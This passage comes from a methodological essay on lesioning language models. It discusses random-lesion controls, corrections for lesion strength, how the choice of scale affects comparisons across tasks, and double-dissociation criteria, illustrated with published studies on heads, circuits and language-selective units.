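Even an unexplained loss of 0.24 may not be convincing. If the intact model scores 85% on the history test and chance is 25%, that loss is about 14 percentage points of accuracy, which is close to the average error of 11 or 12 points in predictions for compressed models. The fourth step, comparing the targeted lesion with random ones, is therefore essential. If 10 of 100 random lesions leave an unexplained loss at least as large on the history test, the targeted lesion is not unusual.

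The first step takes the most computation. Wang and Bagci found that fragilities from other model families predicted a model's accuracy after compression almost as well as its own fragilities did, with errors of 0.117–0.125. Published fragilities might therefore be enough for a rough check, though the result for GPTQ is a reason not to rely on them.

KL divergence is a poor substitute for the calibration tasks if the conversion from KL divergence to lost accuracy has to come from other models. Wang and Bagci fitted a curve relating the two in seven models and tested it on the eighth. The curve's predictions were worse than assuming the same average drop in accuracy for every damaged version. Researchers can still use KL divergence to match the strength of lesions within one model.

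### Damage in one place

The remedy assumes that damage in a particular place can cause losses that random damage does not. In a control relevant to this assumption, Wang and Bagci removed consecutive layers just before the last one, rather than random layers, and correlated the effects on tasks with those of noise. They expected lower agreement than between two kinds of random damage.

They had planned to test at least five models, but only three had enough measurable tasks, so the test counts as not met. All three went in the expected direction:

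| Model | Late layers and noise | Between kinds of random damage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The comparison somewhat favours the prediction, because the figures for random damage are averages over three runs, whereas removing the late layers gives only one result per dose. Single runs of two kinds of random damage agree at about 0.78, which still leaves a sizeable difference in all three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the order under noise did not hold for late layers at all.

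But Qwen2.5-7B also behaved unusually under damage that was not confined to one place. When Wang and Bagci stored its weights in two bits, the task effects agreed with those under random damage at only 0.22–0.42, although agreement was high in most other models. The kind of damage, as well as its place, can therefore change the expected order, so the random lesions should be of the same kind as the targeted one.

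A similar problem appears in much smaller networks. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* examines a network that simulates how people name animals and artefacts. When the network was trained on one set of patterns, removing connections or adding noise to the weights reproduced the different naming deficits of two groups of patients. When it was trained on another set, removing connections harmed the naming of artefacts more than the naming of animals, the reverse of the deficit in one of the patient groups. The architecture was the same both times, so the selective loss also depended on what the network had learned.

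### Random lesions of equal size

Most lesion studies use only random lesions of equal size as a control. Sometimes this is enough to reject a claim about location. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), lesions of selected units reproduced the naming errors of people with aphasia, but random lesions of the same size did so equally well in the aggregate. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies models that combine two kinds of layer. Removing one kind gave similar mean accuracy over five benchmarks to removing the same number of layers at random.

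A random lesion of the same size doesn't control for lesion strength when the targeted lesion does more harm. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that lesions of selected units lowered scores on a clinical aphasia test much more than random lesions of the same size, especially at high doses, and interprets this as evidence that the selected units are functionally relevant. But a stronger lesion will widen the gaps between fragile and robust tasks even if it isn't specific to any of them.

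*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports an extreme case in which lesioning one component of the MLPs reduced the average response length to 1.0, compared with 36.3 after random lesions of the same size. The lesioned parts clearly matter, but the model wrote only punctuation without them, so it couldn't show a selective deficit.

A better comparison is to increase the random damage until it harms the model as much as the targeted lesion does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) does this for a small set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, by testing how many random neurons must be removed to cause a comparable collapse. Researchers could then compare the losses on individual tasks. The paper also lesions the same number of random neurons within each type of weight matrix. This does far less harm, so the type of matrix alone doesn't explain the collapse.

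Random lesions should also come from the same layers as the targeted ones. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares selected attention heads with ten random sets of equal size from the same layers. In the first layer of some models, removing any five heads was destructive, so a large drop there is weak evidence about the selected five. In one model, removing the heads selected for the name task had 34 times the effect of removing random heads. This ratio is unreliable because removing the random sets changed accuracy by an average of −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The true average could easily be zero, which would make the ratio infinite. A more stable measure is the difference between the targeted and random effects, relative to the spread of the random effects.

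### Two claims that pass the test

The expected loss can also strengthen a claim about location. Bair and colleagues compared the five heads they had selected for GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B with five random heads. The table gives the changes in accuracy:

| Task | Five selected heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | +0.9 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | −1.0 | −1.1 |

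The general benchmarks, which serve as calibration tasks, lost about as much from lesioning random heads as from lesioning the selected ones, so the two lesions were about equally strong by that measure. GSM8K is somewhat fragile, since it lost 6 points from lesioning random heads, but that accounts for only a small part of the 40.6 points it lost from lesioning the selected ones.

The estimate of strength is imprecise because scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed. Even if the selected heads did twice as much nonspecific damage as the random ones, the expected loss on GSM8K would be only about 12 points. Replacing the heads' outputs with their mean instead of zero caused similar losses (36.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on the general benchmarks), so the inserted zeros don't explain the GSM8K loss either.

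*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) runs a similar test on neurons that respond to one language. Its control shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting random neurons did about 1% as much damage to the target language as shifting the selected neurons. It harmed the target language and the others equally (0.013 on the paper's measure), so the target language was no more fragile than the others. Shifting the selected neurons harmed the other languages less, by 0.006. However, the random lesions were very weak, so they don't show whether the languages would be equally robust under heavier damage.

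Fragility alone also can't explain why different lesions harm different tasks. Han and colleagues found that lesioning neurons for language tasks lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% in other domains. The lesioned models reasoned largely as before but made grammatical errors. When neurons for physical reasoning were lesioned instead, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. If each task had a fixed fragility, changing the strength of the lesion could not reverse which task suffered more.

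### Can the correction remove real effects?

Neurologists have a similar problem because large strokes tend to cause more severe deficits and also damage more regions. *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size* compares two ways of correcting for this. The first includes lesion size when testing each small volume of the brain. This correction was apparently too weak. For overall severity, picture naming and semantic deficits, damage to the regions it identified was no more closely related to the deficit than lesion size was.

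The second correction removes the part of each patient's deficit score that lesion size can predict. It eliminated the effects for overall severity and naming, but it also removed large parts of the effects for producing and recognising speech, where lesion location did matter. The paper warns that this correction may produce false negatives.

Subtracting the expected loss from a language model's scores carries the same risk. If the calibration tasks share an ability with the task under study, a lesion of that ability looks like strong unspecific damage. If such a lesion raised the estimated strength in the example above from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected retention on history would fall from 0.86 to 0.74, and the unexplained loss would shrink from 0.24 to 0.12. Researchers can check for this by using calibration tasks that need different abilities and leaving them out one at a time.

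Correcting for lesion volume also penalises some brain regions and favours others, because damage to some regions usually comes with large lesions. *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia* raises this problem and reports its results with and without the correction. Researchers who lesion language models can avoid part of the problem, because they choose the size and place of each lesion independently. But if a part serves every task, as the first layer's attention heads seem to in some models, removing it lowers performance on all of them, and general damage may then account for the whole drop on any one task. The correction tests whether a lesion affects a task selectively, so it can miss a part that is essential to that task and others.

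## Which conclusions survive every choice of scale?

The choice of scale does not affect which of two lesions did more harm to a single task, because accuracy, above-chance retention, log-odds and d′ all put the scores on that task in the same order. Any conclusion that depends only on this order holds on every scale. However, the choice among the corrections described so far can change which of two tasks a lesion appears to have harmed more.

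### Differences that a new scale can remove

In statistics, two factors interact if their effects are not additive. In a lesion study, the factors are the lesion and the task, and they interact if the gap between two lesions is wider on one task than on the other. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The transformations that matter here are monotone, meaning they can stretch or compress the scale but keep the scores in order.

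The table gives three invented results for two open-answer tasks.

| Result | Task | Accuracy after lesion 1 | Accuracy after lesion 2 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable | A | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
| | B | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Lesions cross over | A | 50% | 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| | B | 70% | 40% | −30 | −1.25 |
| Tasks cross over | A | 50% | 90% | 40 | 2.20 |
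| | B | 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.54 |

In the removable result, the gap between the lesions is twice as wide on B as on A in percentage points, but equally wide on both tasks in log-odds. The gap is wider on A when error rates are compared as ratios. Lesion 1 causes twice as many errors as lesion 2 on A (20% versus 10%), but only 1.5 times as many on B (60% versus 40%).

In a crossover, lesion 1 lowers accuracy more than lesion 2 on task A but less on task B. Converting accuracy to log-odds or any other monotone scale can change the size of these two gaps but not their signs, so it can't make the gaps equal.

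In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls further between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. He drew four curves that relate the quality of the stored information to the probability of a correct answer. Under two of them, the condition with the larger drop in recall lost information faster. Under the third, both conditions lost it equally fast, and under the fourth, the condition with the larger drop lost it more slowly. If researchers assume only that better information leads to more correct answers, they can interpret a crossover but not a difference in the size of two drops. Loftus adds that assuming an S-shaped curve doesn't help, because such a curve gets steeper in one part and flatter in another.

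Medical data contain both interactions that depend on the scale and interactions that survive any rescaling. Berrington de González and Cox describe a study in which smokers had 21.7 times the lung-cancer risk of people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, and non-smokers exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times that risk. People exposed to both should have 30.9 times the risk if the effects add and 221.3 times if they multiply. The estimate was 43.1, so the two exposures seem nearly independent on the additive scale but seem to weaken each other on the multiplicative scale. In another study, women of normal weight who had used a hormone therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not, but among obese women the ratio was 0.67. Because the direction reverses, no rescaling of risk could make the therapy's effect the same in both groups.

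A difference that a change of scale can remove can still be real. Berrington de González and Cox point out that accepting only reversals as evidence would mean missing important interactions. They also warn against switching to a scale that is hard to interpret just to remove an interaction. In a lesion study, researchers can't tell from accuracies alone whether such a difference is real. They need a reason to prefer one scale, such as measurements of the answer margins.

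### One scale for both tasks, or one for each?

In the third result in the table, lesion 1 does more harm than lesion 2 on both tasks, but the order of the tasks changes. Task A has the lower score after lesion 1 (50%, against 70% for B) and the higher score after lesion 2 (90%, against 80%). The gap between the two lesions is wider for A on any scale shared by both tasks, because B's range from 70% to 80% lies inside A's range from 50% to 90%.

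If each task has its own scale, a researcher could stretch task B's scale until the gap between the two lesions matched the gap on task A. Separate scales can remove any difference between the tasks as long as the lesions have the same order on both. The only difference that survives every choice of scales is a crossover, in which one lesion does more damage on task A and the other does more on task B.

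A shared scale is valid only if equal accuracies mean equal underlying performance, which is doubtful when tasks differ in format or number of options. In signal detection theory, for example, 82% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 2.0 with four options but only 1.3 with two. Allowing each task its own scale is therefore the safer way to test whether a difference must be real.

Choosing a separate scale for each task is too permissive a way to show that two effects are equal, because the researcher can choose scales that produce that result. Birnbaum (1982) questions a similar practice in psychology, in which researchers fitted a separate transformation to each repetition of an experiment and then tested the transformed data as if the fitting had used no degrees of freedom.

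Some results without a crossover can still hold if we know the general shape of the scale. Suppose accuracy rises with the answer margin, but less and less steeply, as it does above 50% in the normal-margin model. Two lesions leave accuracy at 75% and 95% on task A, and at 70% and 80% on task B. A's gap is wider in points and also lies higher on the curve, where each point represents a larger change in margin, so A's gap in margin is wider too for any curve of this shape. If A's scores were 85% and 95% and B's were 60% and 80%, the flattening alone might explain B's wider gap in points. This reasoning again requires the same curve for both tasks.

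### What neuropsychologists learned from patients

The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman faced this problem in the 1970s when they examined claims that schizophrenia impairs some abilities more than others. Patients did worse than healthy people on most tests, and the Chapmans warned that a larger deficit on one test might only mean that the test had more discriminating power (it separated able from less able people more sharply).

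Discriminating power depends on a test's difficulty and on its reliability, the share of score variation that reflects real differences between people. In classical test theory, the observed gap between two groups, in standard deviations, is the true gap multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If patients are truly one standard deviation below healthy people in two abilities, a test of one with a reliability of 0.9 shows a gap of 0.95, and a test of the other with a reliability of 0.5 shows 0.71. The Chapmans therefore recommended matching tests on difficulty and reliability in healthy people before giving them to patients. In language models, measuring each task's fragility with random damage serves a similar purpose.

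The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice applied similar reasoning to single patients. A patient who can do task A but not task B may have mild general damage if B is harder, so a single dissociation is weak evidence for separate abilities. A second patient with the opposite problem is better evidence, but Shallice insisted that one patient must do better than the other on A and worse on B. Comparing each patient's own scores on the two tasks isn't enough.

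The third result in the table shows why. A single kind of damage could produce these scores, even though the pattern looks like a double dissociation, with the model better at B after lesion 1 and better at A after lesion 2. Suppose the intact model scores 95% on A and 81% on B, A is 4.4 times as fragile as B, and lesion 1 is 12 times as strong as lesion 2. The fragility model then predicts 49% on A and 70% on B after lesion 1, and 90% on A and 80% on B after lesion 2, which are almost exactly the scores in the table. By Shallice's criterion this is not a double dissociation, because lesion 1 harms performance on both tasks more than lesion 2 does.

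In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued that even a double dissociation that meets this criterion doesn't require two processes. A single process might help one task and hinder the other, so changing it would move the two scores in opposite directions. They proposed a stricter test, called reversed association, in which the two scores must rise or fall together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others.

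A lesion study can often meet this test because the intact model provides a third condition. If the intact model outperforms both lesioned models on both tasks, both scores fall from the intact model to either lesioned model. If each lesioned model also outperforms the other on one task, then from one lesioned model to the other, one score rises and the other falls. No single quantity can explain the scores of all three models if each task's accuracy either always rises or always falls with that quantity.

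Max Coltheart and Martin Davies replied to Dunn and Kirsner in 2003 that data never logically guarantee a theory in any science, but that a double dissociation can still support the theory that explains it best. This is fair, but it leaves open which explanation is best. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 nats to the margins on task A and 1 nat to those on task B, and another part does the reverse. Lesioning each part in turn could produce a crossover even though both tasks use both parts. The crossover would show that the parts contribute in different proportions, which is a weaker conclusion than that each task has its own module.

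### Comparing lesions on the same task

Comparing lesions on the same task, as in the earlier example of early and late attention heads, avoids most of the problems of scale. The lesions might still differ in overall strength, so researchers should test each on several tasks and look for cases where one lesion lowers accuracy more on one task and the other lowers it more on another.

Sampling error easily produces crossovers. If two lesions do equal harm on each of two tasks, the lesion that appears more harmful will differ between the tasks in about half of all experiments. The difference between the lesions should therefore be significant on both tasks, in opposite directions. With a two-sided 5% test on each task, at most 2.5% of experiments will meet this standard by chance, even if the lesions really differ on one task. The risk of a false crossover grows with the number of comparisons,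 and ten lesions on ten tasks give 2,025 ways to choose two lesions and two tasks.

It is a borderline case when two lesions differ on one task and do equal harm to the other. Loftus counts this as a crossover, because a gap of zero stays zero on any scale. But an experiment can show only that a gap is small. Lesioning the five attention heads that Bair and colleagues selected lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 34.6 points more than lesioning random heads did, while the two lesions differed by 0.1 points on the general benchmarks. If the selected lesion really did 0.3 points more harm to the general benchmarks, rescaling each task separately could make the two gaps equal. But the new scales would have to treat 0.3 points on these multiple-choice benchmarks as equivalent to 34.6 points on GSM8K, which is hard to justify.

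### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani applied the fixed-task design to circuits. They searched five models of about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters for the parts that matter on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, copying a colour from a passage, and two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). A part belonged to a task's circuit if it ranked among the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. For each task, they then zeroed its own circuit and the circuits of the other five tasks, and tested the model on 200 new items.

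Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task lost when they zeroed its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it lost when they zeroed each of the other five circuits. The table shows this gap in percentage points, averaged over tasks and models. EAP-IG and RelP are two methods that use gradients to estimate a part's importance.

| Parts in the circuit | EAP-IG, zeros | EAP-IG, means | RelP, zeros | RelP, means |
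|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | 29.4 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Lesioning another task's circuit did almost as much harm as lesioning the task's own when the circuits consisted of heads and MLPs, but much less when they consisted of neurons. The average gap of 5.4 points hides large differences between models. With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three models.

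Subtracting chance and dividing by the intact model's above-chance accuracy would multiply a task's gap by a positive number, so it couldn't change which circuits did more harm on that task. It could change the average over tasks, because it would give more weight to tasks that the intact model does poorly. For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also report the gap as a share of intact accuracy. The gap is 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLPs, compared with 26.0 and 0.4 points, so it is much larger for neurons on both scales.

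A nonlinear scale can reverse even the gap on a single task, because the gap compares one circuit with the average of five others. Suppose lesioning a task's own circuit leaves 40% accuracy, while lesioning one of the others leaves 1% and lesioning each of the remaining four leaves 50%. The task's own circuit then does slightly more harm than the average of the others (40.2%) in percentage points, but less in log-odds. Counting how often the task's own circuit is the most harmful of the six avoids this problem. If the circuits were equally strong, it would be the most harmful by chance in one case in six, or 5 of the 30 combinations of task and model.

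Comparisons of Li and Subramani's necessity score across tasks are more vulnerable, because the score divides the accuracy drop by intact accuracy without subtracting chance. Gemma-2-2B Instruct scores 57% on Boolean logic. If the lesioned model guesses between "true" and "false", accuracy can fall by only 7 points, so necessity can't exceed about 0.12, however important the circuit is. The lesioned model can choose any token, so the limit would be higher if it stopped answering "true" or "false". The low necessity for Boolean logic is therefore poor evidence that the task depends less on its circuit than other tasks do. Li and Subramani make a similar point about Gemma-2-2B, which scored only 51% on the test items.

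A lesion strong enough to leave every task at the floor would also hide any specific effect. This is a risk in the two Gemma models, where the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs consist almost entirely of MLPs. In Gemma-2-2B, any two of these circuits share about 20 of their roughly 24 parts, so zeroing one is nearly the same lesion as zeroing the other, and either removes most of the model's 26 MLPs. Smaller lesions did show a specific effect in most models, where the addition circuit was specific to addition when circuits contained only the top 1% of parts.

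The neuron circuits differ greatly in size, which strengthens some results and weakens others. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge is the smallest of the six, with about 170 neurons. Zeroing it reduced accuracy on ARC Challenge by more than half, while zeroing the other circuits reduced it by about 30% on average, so circuit size can't explain the difference. Accuracy on copying colours also fell most when its own circuit was zeroed, but that circuit is by far the largest, with about 6,900 neurons, so size might explain part of the effect.

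Li and Subramani found no such specificity for the name task. Zeroing the neurons in its circuit left accuracy unchanged.

### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method for finding the language areas of the human brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, and ranked its units (single numbers in a layer's output) by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. In each of ten models, they lesioned the top 1% of units and, for comparison, three random sets of the same size.

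In all ten models and on all three language benchmarks, accuracy was lower after lesioning the language units than after lesioning random units. In Mistral-7B, for example, accuracy on SyntaxGym, a grammar test, was 33.1% after the language lesion and 79.2% after the random ones. When only 0.125% of units were lesioned, the order was the same in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The claim that the language units matter more for these tasks than random units do therefore holds on any scale.

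The experiment doesn't show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that lesioning the units leaves a model unable to do any task presented in words. To show a dissociation, they would need a second lesion that harmed some other task more, and language less, than the first did.

Some of the differences between tasks that AlKhamissi and colleagues report are removable, meaning that they would disappear on some other scale. Within the GLUE benchmark, performance fell much more on judging a sentence's acceptability or sentiment than on two tests of inference. They suggest that the inference tests may rely on other units. The same pattern could arise if the intact model's accuracy was closer to chance on those tests.

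They also looked for units that serve demanding reasoning by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Lesioning these units should harm performance most on difficult mathematics problems. They name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of three models that fit this prediction, but its scores fit only on some scales. On a four-option test, the lesion lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 38.4% on the easiest problems and from 31.9% to 27.3% on the hardest. The absolute loss was three times as large on the easiest problems (14.0 against 4.6 points), contrary to the prediction. The model did retain a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy on the hardest problems (0.34 against 0.49), as predicted, but this difference is within sampling error because the intact model was so close to chance on those problems.

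### A crossover that may come from an answering habit

In a third search, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units that respond to stories about mistaken beliefs. They tested the lesioned models on stories in which someone moves an object. In false-belief stories, another character is absent during the move and still expects the object in its old place, while in true-belief stories that character sees it move. The model chooses between two answers. The table shows results for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, including the share of answers that name the object's real location, which is calculated from the model's accuracy.

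| Condition | Correct, false belief | Correct, true belief | Names real location, false belief | Names real location, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 63.6% | 68.4% | 36.4% | 68.4% |
| Selected units lesioned | 49.4% | 69.9% | 50.6% | 69.9% |
| Random units lesioned | 59.9% | 58.0% | 40.1% | 58.0% |

Lesioning the selected units lowers accuracy more than lesioning the random units on false-belief items, but less on true-belief items. Both gaps exceed two standard errors if we count only the error from sampling items, and no rescaling can remove them.

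But the last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. The intact model names the real location 32 points more often when the character knows about it. This difference falls to 19 points after lesioning the selected units and 18 after lesioning random ones, so both lesions weakened the distinction about equally. Compared with the random lesion, the selected lesion makes the model name the real location about 11 points more often in both kinds of story, which lowers accuracy when the character doesn't know the real location and raises it when the character does. This is the kind of opposite effect that Dunn and Kirsner described.

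The result for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which AlKhamissi and colleagues give as an example of success, holds up better. The difference between the two kinds of story was 45 points in the intact model, 38 after random lesions and 26 after lesions of the selected units. The selected units therefore seem to matter for the distinction, but a test of an unrelated ability is needed to show that they matter for it specifically.

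### Units for grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses the same general method for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, it selects units using half of the sentence pairs and tests the lesion on the other half. The model is correct on a pair when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. With mean lesions, the losses were 7.9 and 5.8 points. Lesioning the selected units caused the larger loss with both methods, but the gap was almost three times as wide with zeroing, so its size is weak evidence of how specialised the units are. Correcting for the chance level of 50% would double all four losses, leaving their order and the ratio between the gaps unchanged.

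An average can also hide exceptions. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five models lost an average of 3.9. DeepSeek lost 0.8, less than the average loss from random lesions across all models, and the direction of its effect varied between phenomena. A more robust summary would count, for each model, the phenomena on which lesioning the selected units did more harm than lesioning any random set, since that count is the same on any scale. Comparing the size of the losses between phenomena would again make the result depend on differences in margins and intact accuracy.

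The study's main claim, that different kinds of agreement share units, rests on how many selected units two phenomena have in common, not on accuracy. Kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared an average of 15–23% of their units with one another and 6–8% with other phenomena. Changing nouns or verbs without breaking any grammatical rule also selected some of the agreement units (a 13% overlap), so part of the sharing may reflect a general response to altered words.

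According to the study, further interventions are needed to show how much the shared units matter for agreement. Researchers could lesion the units for subject–verb agreement and test whether the model still matches pronouns to the nouns they refer to. They could then lesion the same number of units for an unrelated phenomenon and repeat the test on the same sentence pairs. If the shared units matter, the first lesion should harm pronoun matching more than the second does, while the second should do more harm to the unrelated phenomenon.
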